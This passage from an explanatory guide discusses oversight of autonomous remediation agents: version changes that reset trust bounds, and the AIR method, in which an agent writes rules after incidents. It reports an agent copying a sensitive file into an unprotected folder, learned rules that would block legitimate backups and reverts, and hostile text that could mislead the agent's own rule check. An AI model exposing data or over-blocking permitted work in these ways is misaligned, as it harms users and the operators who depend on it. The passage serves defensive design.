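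Clean runs by the old version therefore don't count towards the bound for the new one. If a new model arrives every few months, the small shop may never reach 60 live cases with any version. It can keep an old version for as long as the vendor supports it, or accept a weaker bound for actions where the caps keep the worst outcome small. It also needs to know when the model changes. Gao and colleagues excluded services that switch between models without notice, and a team should be just as reluctant to let an agent built on such a service act alone.

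An agent that refines its own procedures, as agents do at Malik's highest level, raises the same problem every time it changes them. The shop should let the agent propose each refinement and then test the result as a new version.

### Turning incidents into rules

Demoting an agent after it causes an incident doesn't prevent the same mistake after its next promotion. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes a new rule after each incident. After every step, the system checks whether the agent has just caused a kind of harm that someone described in advance. If so, the agent follows written instructions to contain the damage, abandons its task, and then writes the rule in plain language. The system checks the agent's later plans against that rule before any action runs.

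In one example, the agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, then deletes the copy and writes a rule that blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

Xiao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on agents that write code, do simulated household tasks or use a web browser. When people wrote the incident descriptions, the system detected over 90% of incidents, and the new rules prevented more than 95% from happening again. When a language model wrote them, detection ranged from 85% to 96%, and prevention was around 90%. None of the agents managed cloud systems. Test incidents of the same type were also often very similar, which makes it easier to write a rule that catches the next one.

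The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The system reported no false incidents in 85 safe tasks, but 35 of those were browser tasks, and the agent completed only eight of them. No such test covered the coding agent, which is the closest of the three to a remediation agent. The count is also of false incident reports, so it doesn't directly measure how often a new rule blocks legitimate work.

The shop risks blocking too much. The rule about copying files would also stop a legitimate backup to a user's folder. If a bad revert led to the rule "never revert the web tier", the agent couldn't propose a revert during the next attack. Xiao and colleagues found that some incident descriptions written by a model were so specific that they covered a metal fork in a microwave but no other dangerous object, while some were too vague to identify the risky behaviour. Others called for impossible repairs,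 such as restoring a deleted file. The researchers conclude that people need to check and correct what the model writes.

The agent in AIR also judges for itself whether its plan breaks a rule, so hostile text that misleads the agent could mislead the check too. The shop should treat the agent's rule as a draft. An engineer can turn it into a condition that the gate checks using live data, such as "no eviction while the replica has an unfinished payment". Before switching it on, the engineer replays past cases to confirm that it blocks the bad action and still allows the good ones. The engineer then adds the incident to the replay set, so every later version of the agent has to handle it.
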